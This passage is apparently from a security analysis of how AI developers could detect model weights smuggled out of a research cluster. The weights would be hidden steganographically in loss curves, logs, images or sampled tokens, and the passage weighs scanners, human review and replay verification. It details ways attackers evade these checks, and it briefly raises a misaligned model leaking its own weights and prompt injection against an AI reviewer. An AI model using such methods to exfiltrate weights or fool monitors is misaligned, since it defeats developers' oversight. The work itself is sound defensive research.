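An imperfect attacker would need far longer to steal model weights. In the previous section, an attacker who hid 330 MB a day needed two years to steal a 250 GB copy. Suppose instead that 330 MB is the most an imperfect attacker can safely hide in one day's traffic. The safe total after T days is then 330 MB × √T, so reaching 250 GB would take more than 1,500 years. A 62.5 GB copy would take about 98 years instead of six months. These figures illustrate how the law scales and are not forecasts, because the law does not determine how much the attacker can hide on the first day.

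The evidence for the square root law is good, but its formal proofs cover narrow cases. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves it for carriers in which each element depends statistically on the one before, assuming the attacker makes each change independently. It also reports that earlier theory, supported by detector experiments, pointed to the same relationship in a wide range of practical situations. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* explains how to extend the idea from a batch of files to a single large one. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, calls the law a robust rule of thumb.

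Some versions of the square root law allow slightly more payload. The formula in *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) multiplies the square root by a logarithm. By that formula, an image with 4 million pixels can safely hold about 2.2 times as much as one with 1 million, instead of exactly twice. The study also cautions that the law is not usable as it stands, because the carrier's content matters too. A uniform image is a much less secure hiding place than a highly textured one of the same size.

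The law also offers no protection if the guard checks each file in isolation. An attacker can then keep the error in every file too small to notice, and the total payload grows in proportion to the number of files. To benefit from the law, the guard has to combine evidence over months and decide which files to group together. Rinberg and colleagues point out that no single grouping is correct for every attack. In the systems they studied, the attacker might concentrate the payload in one user's replies, in the first word of many replies, or in all the output from one processor. A guard on a research cluster would have the same difficulty choosing whether to group files by project, machine or file type.

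### An attacker who can run real training jobs

*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises caution about proofs of the square root law. Other models let the payload grow in proportion to the carrier, and they seem to differ mainly in which hiding methods they treat as realistic. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) cites earlier work that exceeds the law's limit by using the attacker's ability to write to the carrier, even when the guard knows the honest distribution.

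No published work settles which case applies to research traffic, but an attacker inside a cluster seems closer to proportional growth than one who hides data in photographs. Research files come from software, and the attacker may be able to rerun it with the same settings and new random numbers. This would produce honest samples from the same machines, which is the main requirement of Hopper and colleagues' theorem.

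Whether hidden data is detectable in principle probably depends on the carrier. Evaluation transcripts are the most worrying case, because an attacker who controls the software that picks each token has the exact distribution at each step and can easily draw from it again. The methods that come closest to the entropy ceiling assume that the recipient also knows the distribution, but an outside partner who is still trying to steal the model does not know it. Hopper and colleagues' sampling method avoids this problem but hides less data.

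If the attacker can export only the final score of each training run, every fresh sample requires a complete run, which takes a lot of computing. Hiding 10 bits in one score by selection would take about 1,000 runs, so this method could never deliver a useful part of the weights. Repeating individual steps takes much less computing than repeating whole runs, but the attacker would have to save the state of training and return to it many times. The cluster's operators could notice the extra computing time even if the exported file looked perfect.

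The attacker in the opening example, who changes digits only after the software has calculated them, is in a weaker position because other columns in the table may depend on the same digits. For example, perplexity is often an exponential function of the loss. If the table lists both, changing only one leaves a contradiction that the guard can find from a single row. A careful attacker would change both, but has to know about every such relationship.

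Logs may be the best case for the defender. Their recorded times and durations depend on network traffic, processor temperature and what other people are running, and the attacker may be unable to reproduce these conditions. The square root law is therefore more likely to apply to logs. However, the guard also has to learn what logs without hidden data look like, and some of the reference files may contain hidden data if the attacker was already active when the defender collected them.

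A defender therefore cannot count on the square root law. The law could lengthen a theft from two years to many centuries, but only if the attacker's model of the files stays imperfect, and a patient attacker can use the cluster to improve that model. It is safer to plan for a hidden payload that grows in proportion to the traffic.

### Knowing more than the distribution

In all of these results, the guard knows at most how honest files are distributed, not which file the software should have produced on this occasion. A perfect attacker can therefore encode the payload in the choice of file while still matching the honest distribution.

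The impossibility result does not apply if the guard knows an output's inputs and random seed and can recompute the output from them. The output then has almost no entropy for the guard, as with the evaluation transcripts described earlier, so it can carry almost no hidden data. Even if an altered transcript is plausible for the model, the guard can detect that it differs from the one that seed produces. The attacker must not be free to choose the seed or the inputs, because those choices can also encode hidden data.

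## What can automated scanning catch?

A guard that cannot recompute a file has to look for signs of tampering in the file itself. Scanning software is fast enough to check everything that leaves the cluster. The simplest scanners look for something specific, such as a known piece of the weights, and rarely raise a false alarm. Others look for statistical traces of hidden data, and can catch more but also raise more false alarms.

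### Matching against known weights

Companies use data-loss-prevention software to stop confidential documents from leaving by email or upload. The software calculates a fingerprint, a short number that depends on the content, for each piece of protected material, then looks for the same fingerprints in outgoing files. A developer could do this with its weights. 1 TB of weights contains about 16 billion 64-byte pieces, and storing a 16-byte fingerprint for each takes 250 GB, which fits on one server.

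Matching would catch a researcher who accidentally attaches part of a model to an export, or a thief who copies the weights unchanged. It would not catch the attacker described earlier, because an encrypted fragment shares no recognisable bytes with the original. Even without encryption, rounding the weights to 4 bits changes the stored bytes, so the defender would need a separate set of fingerprints for every form of compression a thief might use. Training also changes the weights, so each saved version needs its own set.

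### Checking the format

A format check compares a file with the rules for its type. In a loss table, the guard could reject extra columns, words in a number field, or data after the end of the table. Thiergart and colleagues adopt NIST's text on preventing exfiltration, which lists both data-loss-prevention tools and devices that enforce strict adherence to formats.

Automated scans work very well against data hidden where nothing should be. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) inserted invisible characters into 160 texts written by language models. A simple scanner that looked for such characters flagged all 160 altered texts and none of the originals.

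As the opening example showed, a format check misses data hidden in permitted values.

### Testing for randomness

Encrypted data contains all 256 byte values about equally often, while English text uses only a few dozen, some far more often than others. A scanner can count the values or try to compress the file. Ordinary text shrinks a good deal and encrypted data does not, so either test would expose an encrypted fragment pasted into a log message.

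The tests fail when the payload replaces data that was already random. Suppose a 1 MB log has 10,000 lines, each with a timestamp that ends in three unpredictable digits. Those digits take up about 12.5 kB of the compressed log, because compression can't shrink them further. If an attacker replaces them with about 12.5 kB of encrypted payload, the compressed log stays the same size.

Counting how often each value appears can still expose an encrypted payload in a field whose normal values are slightly uneven, such as the final bits in the earlier log example, unless the attacker knows about the imbalance and imitates it.

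### Scanning text

Rinberg and colleagues describe two filters that need little compute to check text leaving a model's servers. One, a syntactic filter, uses fixed rules to flag suspicious patterns, such as long sequences of numbers. An attacker can easily evade it by turning the numbers into words or spreading the data over several tokens. On a research cluster, the filter would also flag every legitimate loss curve, because loss curves are long sequences of numbers. It could be useful only for files that should contain prose, such as evaluation transcripts.

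A perplexity filter uses a language model trained on harmless traffic to measure how surprising a text is. If the model gave each token in the text a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. Random characters score far higher than normal prose, so the filter catches a payload pasted in as gibberish. Rinberg and colleagues point out that an attacker can evade this filter too, by hiding data only in word choices to which the model assigns a high probability. Honest research may also set off the filter, because half-trained models often write nonsense and researchers have good reasons to export the transcripts.

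Trained detectors combine several measures of this kind. Dimgba and Williams built one that uses two small language models to calculate 17 features of a text, mostly variants of perplexity. They tested it on 104 answers from two larger models, comparing each answer with versions that carried hidden data. One hiding method steered the model's choice of every token and carried one bit in each. Another replaced words with synonyms and carried one to four bits per answer.

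When set to flag about 1 per cent of clean texts, the detector flagged 51 of the 104 texts with steered tokens but only one of the 104 with synonyms. At a looser setting, the system rewrote enough of the flagged texts to destroy every steered-token payload and 72 of the 104 synonym payloads. It also rewrote 35 of the 104 clean texts.

The detector's failure on synonyms matters less for model weights than it would for a password, because at four bits per answer, a thief would need 500 billion answers to carry a 250 GB copy. The steered-token method can carry as much data as a thief needs, but the detector caught about half of those texts even at the strict setting.

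Better hiding methods are available, though. Dimgba and Williams did not test any that leave the probabilities of the model's words unchanged. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods with security proofs, four of which have this property. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports that trained detectors examining texts from one such method were about 50 per cent accurate, no better than guessing. The theory predicts this result for an attacker who samples from the honest distribution.

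Detection research has also fallen behind research on hiding data. Yan and colleagues counted 148 hiding methods and 60 detectors. Only five of the detectors can be adapted to large language models, and they call work on such adaptation underexplored. Researchers usually test detectors on film reviews, tweets and news, so the results may not apply to evaluation transcripts.

A defender with access to the model can examine both its text and its hidden states, the numbers it calculates while writing. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) tested this on models trained to hide a secret in their answers. When the defender knew the encoding, simple classifiers could read the secret's bits from the hidden states with high accuracy for most encodings. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) then showed that an attacker can train a model to evade such detectors while still leaking, although detection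 was recoverable on one dataset.

For a research cluster, this approach seems most relevant to a misaligned or deliberately corrupted model. It would probably reveal much less if an attacker had tampered only with the software that picks each token, because the model would be unchanged.

### Scanning images

Researchers have studied hidden data in images for longer than hidden data in model-written text. Detecting hidden data is called steganalysis, and the older tests work well against crude hiding methods. *Adaptive Fuzzy Logic-Based Steganographic Encryption Framework* (2026) applied three of them to images whose lowest bits had been directly replaced with payload. The payloads ranged from 0.05 to 0.40 bits per pixel, or about 6 to 50 kB in a one-million-pixel image.

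A chi-square test flagged every altered image at every payload size. It works because direct replacement evens out the counts of neighbouring colour values, which are usually unequal in an unaltered image. A second test caught between 80 and 92 per cent of the altered images, and a third caught between 34 and 42 per cent. These detection rates are weak evidence on their own, because a test that flagged every image, altered or not, would also catch 100 per cent of the altered ones.

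Modern detectors learn from examples of clean and altered images, and they do much worse on images from an unfamiliar source. Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026) measured this problem, known as cover-source mismatch (CSM), in *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*. They used greyscale photographs from three Flickr users, each with a different camera, and tested detectors on 500 pairs of clean and altered images per camera. The payload was heavy, at one bit per non-zero coefficient. Coefficients are the numbers a JPEG file uses to describe detail, so this unit does not convert to a fixed number of bits per pixel. The researchers assumed that the detector's designers knew the hiding method.

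The table shows the share of images each detector got wrong. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Camera | Trained on the same source | Trained on a generic source | Trained on an adapted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | 1% | 38% | 8–10% |
| Nikon | 3% | 33% | 9–12% |
| Canon | 1% | 46% | 25–28% |

The generic source consisted of images from ALASKA, a standard research collection, compressed with the same settings as the Flickr photographs. The remaining differences in processing, such as sharpening and noise reduction, still made the detector nearly useless on the Canon images. For the adapted source, Abecidan and colleagues used 500 unlabelled images from each camera to estimate how its owner had processed them, then processed the ALASKA images the same way. This helped a lot for two cameras and less for the third.

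A research cluster would probably suffer from the same mismatch, because each new image model or plotting library is a new source and the cluster exists to develop new models. Unlike an analyst of Flickr photographs, though, the defender can get as many training images as the detector needs from the cluster. Some of those images might already contain hidden data, but this may not be a serious obstacle. Abecidan and colleagues got similar results whether their 500 sample images were all clean, all altered or a mixture.

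### Scanning metrics and logs

No published study appears to have tested a scanner on loss curves, training metrics or training logs, so nobody can say what share of tampered loss curves a scanner would catch.

The closest published work concerns sensors in a water treatment plant. *Detection of Hidden Data Manipulations Using Statistical Steganalysis for Decision Support* (Sokolov, Chepurna and colleagues, July 2026) adapts image steganalysis to streams of numbers. Its system looks for false readings meant to mislead the plant's operators, not readings that carry a payload. It combines ordinary statistical monitoring with tests on the fine structure of the recorded values. At the chosen setting it caught 86 per cent of manipulations and raised false alarms on 7 per cent of normal data.

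The tests on fine structure work only when a sensor's random noise is less than half the smallest increment it can record. Of the plant's 51 sensors and switches, 33 met this condition. A loss curve almost certainly would not. If the loss fluctuates by about 0.01 between training steps and the software records seven decimals, the noise is 100,000 times the smallest increment. Sokolov and colleagues suggest using their system on audit logs and business metrics, but leave tests on such data to future work.

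Logs and metrics are even harder to scan if the attacker can rerun the software that writes them. *A Framework for Synthetic Stego* points out that the guard can then only compare the new data with past records, which means telling apart two practically identical time series.

A defender can fill part of this gap privately. The NIST text in the SL5 Standard requires organisations to conduct exfiltration tests, in which their own staff try to get data out. Staff could hide harmless random data in copies of real loss curves and count how many of the copies the scanner flags. The result would apply only to the hiding methods they tried.

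### Monitoring volumes over time

A guard can also monitor how much data each project exports, without inspecting the contents. This is well suited to catching an attacker who pads the logs or adds new metrics to make room for more payload.

The invented day of research traffic has 8.4 GB of exports. If the legitimate total varies by about 10 per cent from day to day, an extra 0.5 GB of padding would not stand out on any single day. But if the days are independent, the 30-day average varies by only about 0.15 GB, so 0.5 GB of padding every day would be obvious within a month.

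Research traffic also changes for legitimate reasons, such as a deadline or a new project, so the guard has to keep updating its baseline. Sokolov and colleagues gave their monitors a half-life of seven days, meaning that a reading loses half its weight in that time. With half-lives of one to three days, the ordinary difference between weekdays and weekends pushed false alarms above 12 per cent. With 14 to 30 days, the monitors responded poorly to fast attacks. An attacker could exploit any half-life by increasing the volume so gradually that the baseline rises with it.

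Volume monitoring cannot detect a payload that replaces existing content. In the opening example, the tampered loss curve is the same length as the original.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a scanner with good test results can be hard to use, because altered files are rare. Suppose 100,000 files leave the cluster each day and 10 of them have been altered to hide weight data. A scanner that catches 90 per cent of altered files and flags 1 per cent of unaltered ones raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, and somebody has to examine every alarm. If the false-alarm rate is 0.01 per cent, the scanner raises about 10 false alarms for the same 9 true ones, which is manageable.

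The next table applies the same calculation to the detectors described above. None of them has been tested on research traffic, so the last two rows only show what their published error rates would mean at this scale.

| Scanner | Altered files caught | Honest files flagged | True alarms per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 90% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 |
| Stricter example | 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 10 |
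| Dimgba and Williams, steered tokens | 49% | 1% | 5 | 960 |
| Sokolov and colleagues | 86% | 7% | 9 | 7,000 |

A false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent is also hard to verify. Dimgba and Williams saw one false alarm in 104 clean texts, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.02 to 5 per cent for the true rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.01 per cent, a defender would have to scan about 30,000 clean files without a false alarm.

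The example somewhat understates what scanning can catch, however, because a thief who alters only 10 files a day gets very little out. If the 100,000 files add up to 8.4 GB, the average file is 84 kB. Ten average files hold 840 kB even if the thief fills them completely, and at that rate a copy compressed to 62.5 GB would take about 200 years. To go much faster, the thief has to use very large files, which the guard can single out for closer checks, or alter a large share of all files, which lets the guard combine evidence from many of them.

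### Pooling weak evidence

A guard's gain from combining files follows from the same reasoning as the square root law. If hidden data raises a file's test score by a small amount d, measured in standard deviations, the combined signal from n altered files, relative to the noise, is proportional to d√n.

*Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix* (2025) tested pooling on images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each of 20,000 prompts, the experiment produced one image from a random seed and one from a seed that encoded a payload. The detector was wrong about 48 per cent of the time on a single image, barely better than guessing. Its error fell as it pooled more images.

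A rough calculation shows how much pooling could reduce the error. If the scores follow a bell curve and the images are independent, an error of 48 per cent means that d is about 0.1. Pooling 100 images would then reduce the error to 31 per cent, pooling 1,000 to 6 per cent, and pooling 10,000 to less than one in a million.

Pooling helps only if the hiding method leaves a trace. When the same paper corrected the flaw its detector had exploited, the detector's error rose to almost exactly 50 per cent.

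Pooling also adds up the scanner's own errors. If new plotting software raises the scores of honest charts by the same 0.1, a guard that pools 10,000 charts will report an attack with near certainty when there was none. Frequent checks add false alarms as well. A guard that judges 200 projects every week makes 10,400 judgements a year, and if nearly all the projects are honest, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about 100 false accusations.

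An attacker can respond to pooling by spreading the payload more thinly across files. *StegExpose* (2014), which presents an early tool for bulk image scanning, describes keeping hidden data to a small share of each file as key to avoiding detection.

If the attacker hides a tenth as much in each file and d also falls to a tenth of its value, the guard needs 100 times as many files to reach the same certainty. The theft takes ten times as long, but that gives the guard only ten times as many files to examine, so the attacker is harder to catch over the whole theft. In the invented day of traffic, reducing the hidden share from 4 per cent to 0.4 per cent lengthens the theft of a 250 GB copy from two years to twenty.

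## What can human reviewers add?

Somebody has to examine the alarms that scanners raise, and many secure organisations also want a person to approve data before it leaves. A reviewer at the outbound guard could have two jobs. The first is to notice hidden data in a file, and the second is to judge whether the researcher needs to export the file, whether its contents are what a project like theirs would produce, and whether it is in the right form.

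People cannot spot data hidden in final digits or pixel values, as in the tampered loss curve, because the altered values look as plausible as the true ones. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), a guide to connecting networks of different sensitivity, warns that humans are unreliable at identifying hidden content without technical help, and that they get worse as the data gets longer or arrives more often.

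People are much better suited to the second job. A reviewer who knows the project can ask why a loss table has 40 columns when the team normally uses three, or why an encrypted archive accompanies a chart. For this reason, the Australian guide requires approvers to know the material. Reviewers can also remove hidden data that nobody suspected, for instance by asking for fewer decimals.

### Release review at government guards

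A US security requirement published by STIG Viewer (2025) describes a guard whose automated filters make every decision they can. When they cannot decide, or when the organisation wants a further check, the guard shows the data to an authorised reviewer and waits for the reviewer to respond, for instance by rejecting or forwarding it. Approved data must still pass any remaining filters, which limits the harm a careless or bribed reviewer can do.

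The guard has to show the data as the program that created it would display it. This helps a reviewer judge whether an export makes sense, but it can hide the digits an attacker would use, because a chart omits them and a spreadsheet may round them. Under the Australian guide, manual release should also reveal any hidden content to the reviewer. For a loss table, the guard could display every stored digit, but the reviewer still could not tell whether the digits were genuine.

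Some guards support a second reviewer. CSIAC, a US defence information centre, describes a guard called ISSE that organisations can set up for single or dual review. A fact sheet from the Air Force Research Laboratory (2021) lists human review among the functions of ISSE's successor, X-ARBITOR. A patent application on USPTO.report sets out a longer procedure for files that leave on portable media. The file's owner and at least one member of a review group approve the file. It is then digitally signed, marked as releasable and put through a further check before anyone copies it to the media.

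### Output checking in research data centres

Trusted research environments are secure computer systems where approved researchers analyse confidential records, such as health data. Researchers can take out only their results, and only after staff have checked them. These environments resemble an isolated AI cluster, except that the secret is personal information. For example, a table showing that one person in a small town has a rare disease could identify that person.

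The researcher submits the results they want to release, and checkers compare each one with the rules for its type. If a result breaks a rule, the researcher may have to change and resubmit it. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* explains the main risks for each class of statistic, the reasons for the rules, and how to judge a request for an exception. At the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), two independent checkers must review every output by hand, according to *SOAR*, a project description from DARE UK, a British programme for secure data research. The ONS service supports more than 800 projects.

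The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) describes a similar service for health data, which received 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, with a median of five files each. Checkers answered 49 per cent of requests within two days and 91 per cent within seven. Of the 75 reviews they timed, about 55 per cent took less than 10 minutes and about 95 per cent took less than 30. The ONS service takes five days to respond. Researchers can wait that long for a finished paper to be cleared, but not for a loss curve they need to plan the next day's experiment.

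These figures measure speed, not accuracy. The Bennett Institute did not report how many problems its checkers missed.

Software can do part of the checking. *SACRO*, a report on tools for semi-automated checking, describes replacements for common commands in Python, R and Stata that produce the usual result along with an assessment of its disclosure risk. The ONS spent 14 months exploring how such a tool could fit into its checks. An AI cluster could use the same approach, but the assessment would have to run on equipment the attacker does not control, because an attacker who can alter a loss curve could also falsify its risk assessment.

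A larger difficulty is that output checking exists to catch honest mistakes. DARE UK's *SOAR making research output checking faster and safer* describes the purpose of output checking as preventing accidental disclosure. A checker asks whether a number reveals something about a person, not whether someone chose its last digits to convey a message. Years of successful output checking would therefore be no evidence that checkers can stop deliberate encoding.

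### How often people miss rare targets

Even a reviewer who looks only for visible oddities has to stay alert through thousands of legitimate files. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered pictures, somewhat like airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did.

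Fleck and Mitroff obtained similar results in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among photographs of toys, birds, clothing and fruit. Each person saw 1,400 displays, in blocks where tools were common, uncommon or rare. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
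|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that many participants had seen the tool but pressed the usual key too quickly. If release reviewers make the same mistake, a guard could easily reduce these errors by holding approved files for an hour so that reviewers can withdraw hasty approvals.

Haste probably doesn't fully explain why people miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, improved the detection of rare ones, and they also increased false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 60 participants and attributed most of the extra misses to wandering attention (*Low prevalence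 targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Their rare targets appeared in one display in ten, so the attention of someone reviewing nearly uniform exports would have even more opportunity to wander.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets are rare, people become much more willing to say that no target is present, but their ability to tell targets from other items does not reliably change. Professional searchers showed no significant advantage over novices. The effect was larger in experiments where participants learned after every answer whether they were right. Release reviewers seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate how much rarity affects them. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which may mean journals favoured striking results.

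Few of those studies used targets rarer than 1 per cent. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on players who searched for 78 kinds of illegal item in an airport-screening game. The players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

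In the earlier example of 10 altered files among 100,000, the rate is even lower, at 0.01 per cent. But a release reviewer would have minutes for each file, while Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per display. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and cite a large radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. Deciding whether an export makes sense also depends more on reasoning than on visual search.

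The exact miss rates therefore do not apply to release review, but the general tendency probably does, because a reviewer who has approved thousands of honest tables has good reason to expect the next one to be honest too.

A defender can test reviewers in the same way as scanners, by planting files such as a table with an unexplained column, but this may not improve the reviewers much. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that inserting known targets and giving feedback reduced misses, but mostly for the kinds of target inserted. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people screen each case.

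A weight thief has to get many files past review, which gives reviewers repeated chances to notice one. Suppose a thief sends ten visibly odd files in a day and a reviewer has only a 27 per cent chance of noticing each. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all ten is 0.73¹⁰, or about 4 per cent. Repetition doesn't help reviewers detect loss curves altered only in their final digits, because the chance of noticing each one is practically zero.

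### How many reviewers a cluster would need

Reviewing 100,000 files a day at two minutes each would take 200,000 minutes, or about 417 people working eight-hour days without breaks. Two minutes is realistic, since the typical OpenSAFELY request has five files and about half of the timed reviews took less than 10 minutes.

If the cluster instead released 500 summary reports a day and each took 10 minutes to review, about 10 reviewers would be enough. They would also have time to learn what each project does, which they need to know for the job they are good at. A fixed report format would make unusual content easier to spot.

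Reviewers could instead check only the files that scanners flag. At 10 minutes per alarm, handling the 1,000 false alarms a day from the earlier example would take about 21 people. They could resolve an alarm about an unusually large file by asking the researcher to explain it. For an alarm about the statistics of final digits, they would have nothing to look at and would have to recompute the file or reject it.

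A language model could read all 100,000 files and compare each with the stated purpose of its project. None of the output-checking work described above measures how well a language model would do this. DARE UK's *Semi-automated Checking of Research Outputs and Support for AI (SACRO)* treats AI models as outputs that may leak personal data, not as reviewers.

Some limits of language-model reviewers are predictable without measurements. A language model can process digits that a chart does not show, but it can't tell whether random-looking digits are genuine any better than other scanners can. An attacker could also put text in an export that steers the model towards approving it. If the defender fears that the protected model is trying to leak its own weights, a copy of that model is a poor choice of reviewer.

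### Two-person approval

A large review staff gives an attacker more people to bribe. If one approval is enough, a bribed reviewer can release even an obviously suspicious file, such as an encrypted archive of stolen weights, unless another filter stops it.

Suppose the guard assigns files at random among ten reviewers, two of whom take bribes. With one reviewer per file, a bribed reviewer handles one file in five on average. With two reviewers per file, only one file in 45 goes to both bribed reviewers, and at least one honest reviewer sees each of the others. If only one of the ten takes bribes, an honest reviewer sees every file.

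The attacker must not be able to choose the reviewers, or to resubmit a rejected file until it reaches a pair who will approve it. The guard can prevent this by recording rejections and sending a resubmitted file back to the people who rejected it.

A second reviewer also catches some honest mistakes. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* distinguishes random misses from those caused by the target or the display. If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of visibly odd files at random, only 9 per cent will get past both. The reviewers should decide separately, since one who knows a colleague has approved a file may look less carefully.

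If one reviewer misses hidden data because the data itself is hard to detect, a second reviewer will probably miss it too. The extreme case is data hidden in the final digits of a loss curve's values. Two honest reviewers would approve that curve as readily as one, so the person who tampered with it has no need to bribe either.

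## Can an output be checked by computing it again?

Scanners and reviewers can examine only the file. A guard that can rerun the research software on a trusted machine, with the same code, inputs and random seed, can compare the file with the expected output, and any digit the attacker changed will not match.

Rounding complicates the comparison, because the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) adds many numbers in an order that can change with its workload, so the same calculation can end in different digits. To pass the check, an attacker has to hide the payload within this variation.

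### Replaying a language model's answers

Rinberg and colleagues developed this kind of check for servers that run a language model for the public. They assume the attacker controls the whole server. A log outside the attacker's reach records every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server picks logged answers at random and checks them with a trusted copy of the model and its code.

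The check relies on how the software picks each token. The model gives every possible next token a score. The widely used program vLLM then applies Gumbel-max sampling, which adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The seed determines these random numbers, so the same scores and seed always produce the same token.

The verification server feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass, which gives the scores at every position. It then uses the scores and the seed to work out which token would have been picked at each position. The server does not write a new answer, because a single different token would change everything after it. Reading an answer this way is typically 3 to 10 times faster than writing it.

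The server estimates how likely an honest run with the same seed, but slightly different rounding, would be to pick the logged token, because counting mismatches would treat rounding errors and tampering alike. If the two highest totals are 7.31 and 7.30, rounding could plausibly lead to either token, but it is unlikely to explain a logged token whose total is 4.00. The server flags tokens whose likelihood falls below a threshold, which the developer sets by testing honest answers.

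### The security game and its theorems

Rinberg and colleagues define security through a game. The attacker receives n random bits, which stand for the encrypted weights, and writes an answer of ℓ tokens. The attacker loses if the checking rule flags the answer. Otherwise, an outside partner tries to reconstruct all n bits from the answer. A blind guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the rule is secure if no attacker can exceed that probability by more than a small amount ε. The probability that the rule flags an honest answer must also be at most α.

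Theorem 5.1 applies when both the attacker and the partner know the seed. The rule flags an answer if its surprisal, −log₂ of its likelihood, averages τ bits per token or more. Because likelihoods add up to 1, at most 2^(ℓτ) different answers of ℓ tokens can pass, and choosing among them conveys at most ℓτ bits. At an invented threshold of 0.1 bits per token, a 500-token answer could carry at most 50 bits.

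The theorem also gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, but this limit is not useful in practice, so the rate has to be measured. The limit falls below 100 per cent only when τ exceeds the roughly 16 bits needed to specify any token in the vocabulary, and a threshold that high no longer restricts the attacker.

Theorem 5.3 applies when the partner does not know the seed. It assumes that the rule permits q tokens at a random fraction p of positions and only one token at the rest. Rinberg and colleagues suggest p = 0.02 and q = 2, based on their experiments. The theorem also assumes that the seed is longer than the answer, that each token's random number depends on the tokens before it, and that the attacker has time to try only a limited number of alternatives. The payload is then at most (p + δ) log₂ q bits per token, where δ is a small margin. For the suggested values, this is slightly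 more than 0.02 bits per token, or about 10 bits in a 500-token answer.

**Theorem 5.2** adds a stricter condition, that the server receives the random number for the next token only after committing to the current one. An attacker then cannot look ahead for useful positions. The limit should be lower than in Theorem 5.3, but the printed formula is

log₂ q − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) log₂(q − 1)

where h is the entropy of a coin with the given probability of heads. With p = 0.02 and q = 2, it gives 0.86 bits per token, about 40 times the limit in Theorem 5.3. The cause is probably a slip. The formula treats every forced token as the opposite of the one the attacker wanted, whereas a random token would match half the time. Allowing for this gives about 0.0003 bits per token.

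Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker might find prompts with more near-ties than usual, or that near-ties might not occur independently. They expect a skilled attacker to get close to the limit in Theorem 5.1. Theorem 5.1 is also safer for a research cluster to rely on, because researchers often publish their seeds so others can repeat the work.

### What the experiments found

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. They counted the tokens the rule would accept at each position and assumed that the attacker could choose freely among them, rather than simulating a particular attack. This assumption overstates what a real attacker could send.

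The likelihood estimate gave the worst possible score to about 0.1 per cent of honest tokens from the 30-billion-parameter model, so the researchers added a second test, based on how highly the model had ranked the token before the software added random numbers. They call a token that fails the likelihood test "suspicious" if it ranks near the top and "dangerous" otherwise. If about eight ranks count as near the top, a suspicious token can convey about 3 bits.

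On the largest model, this reduced the extractable information to less than 0.5 per cent, a slowdown of more than 200 times. The paper's abstract gives the false-positive rate for this result as 10⁻², or 1 per cent, but its introduction gives it as 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01 per cent. The text of the results section gives no number, but its plots show the rate in per cent, which favours the lower figure. With 500-token transcripts, a rate of 0.01 per cent would produce about one false flag in every 20 transcripts, while 1 per cent would produce about five in each transcript.

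The 200-fold slowdown is relative to an attacker who fills all the traffic with payload. If the 0.5 per cent is a share of the about 16 bits that a freely chosen token can carry, it equals about 0.08 bits per token. The careful attacker in the invented day of research traffic hides 1 bit per token, so the check would slow that attacker by a factor of only about 12.

### Telling rounding from tampering

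Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed the same kind of score at the same time in *DiFR*, mainly so that customers can check whether a provider runs the model it advertises. With a shared seed, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched. Using the score, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly.

In one of their tests, which resembles a slow leak, the software chose 1 per cent of tokens at random from the top 2 or top 32 candidates, ignoring the model's probabilities. An attacker who made those choices deliberately could convey about 0.01 or 0.05 bits per token, respectively. Both faults were easy to detect from the score in a model with 8 billion parameters. In a 30-billion-parameter model, the top-2 fault was not detectable from the average score, but it was reliably detectable from 10,000 tokens using a statistic based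 only on rare, large deviations.

Averaging failed there partly because the researchers accepted results from different types of GPU as honest, which makes tampering harder to detect. When the verifier used the same GPUs and software as the provider, it could detect even the smallest faults within a few thousand tokens. A developer that owns both the research cluster and the verifier can match them in this way.

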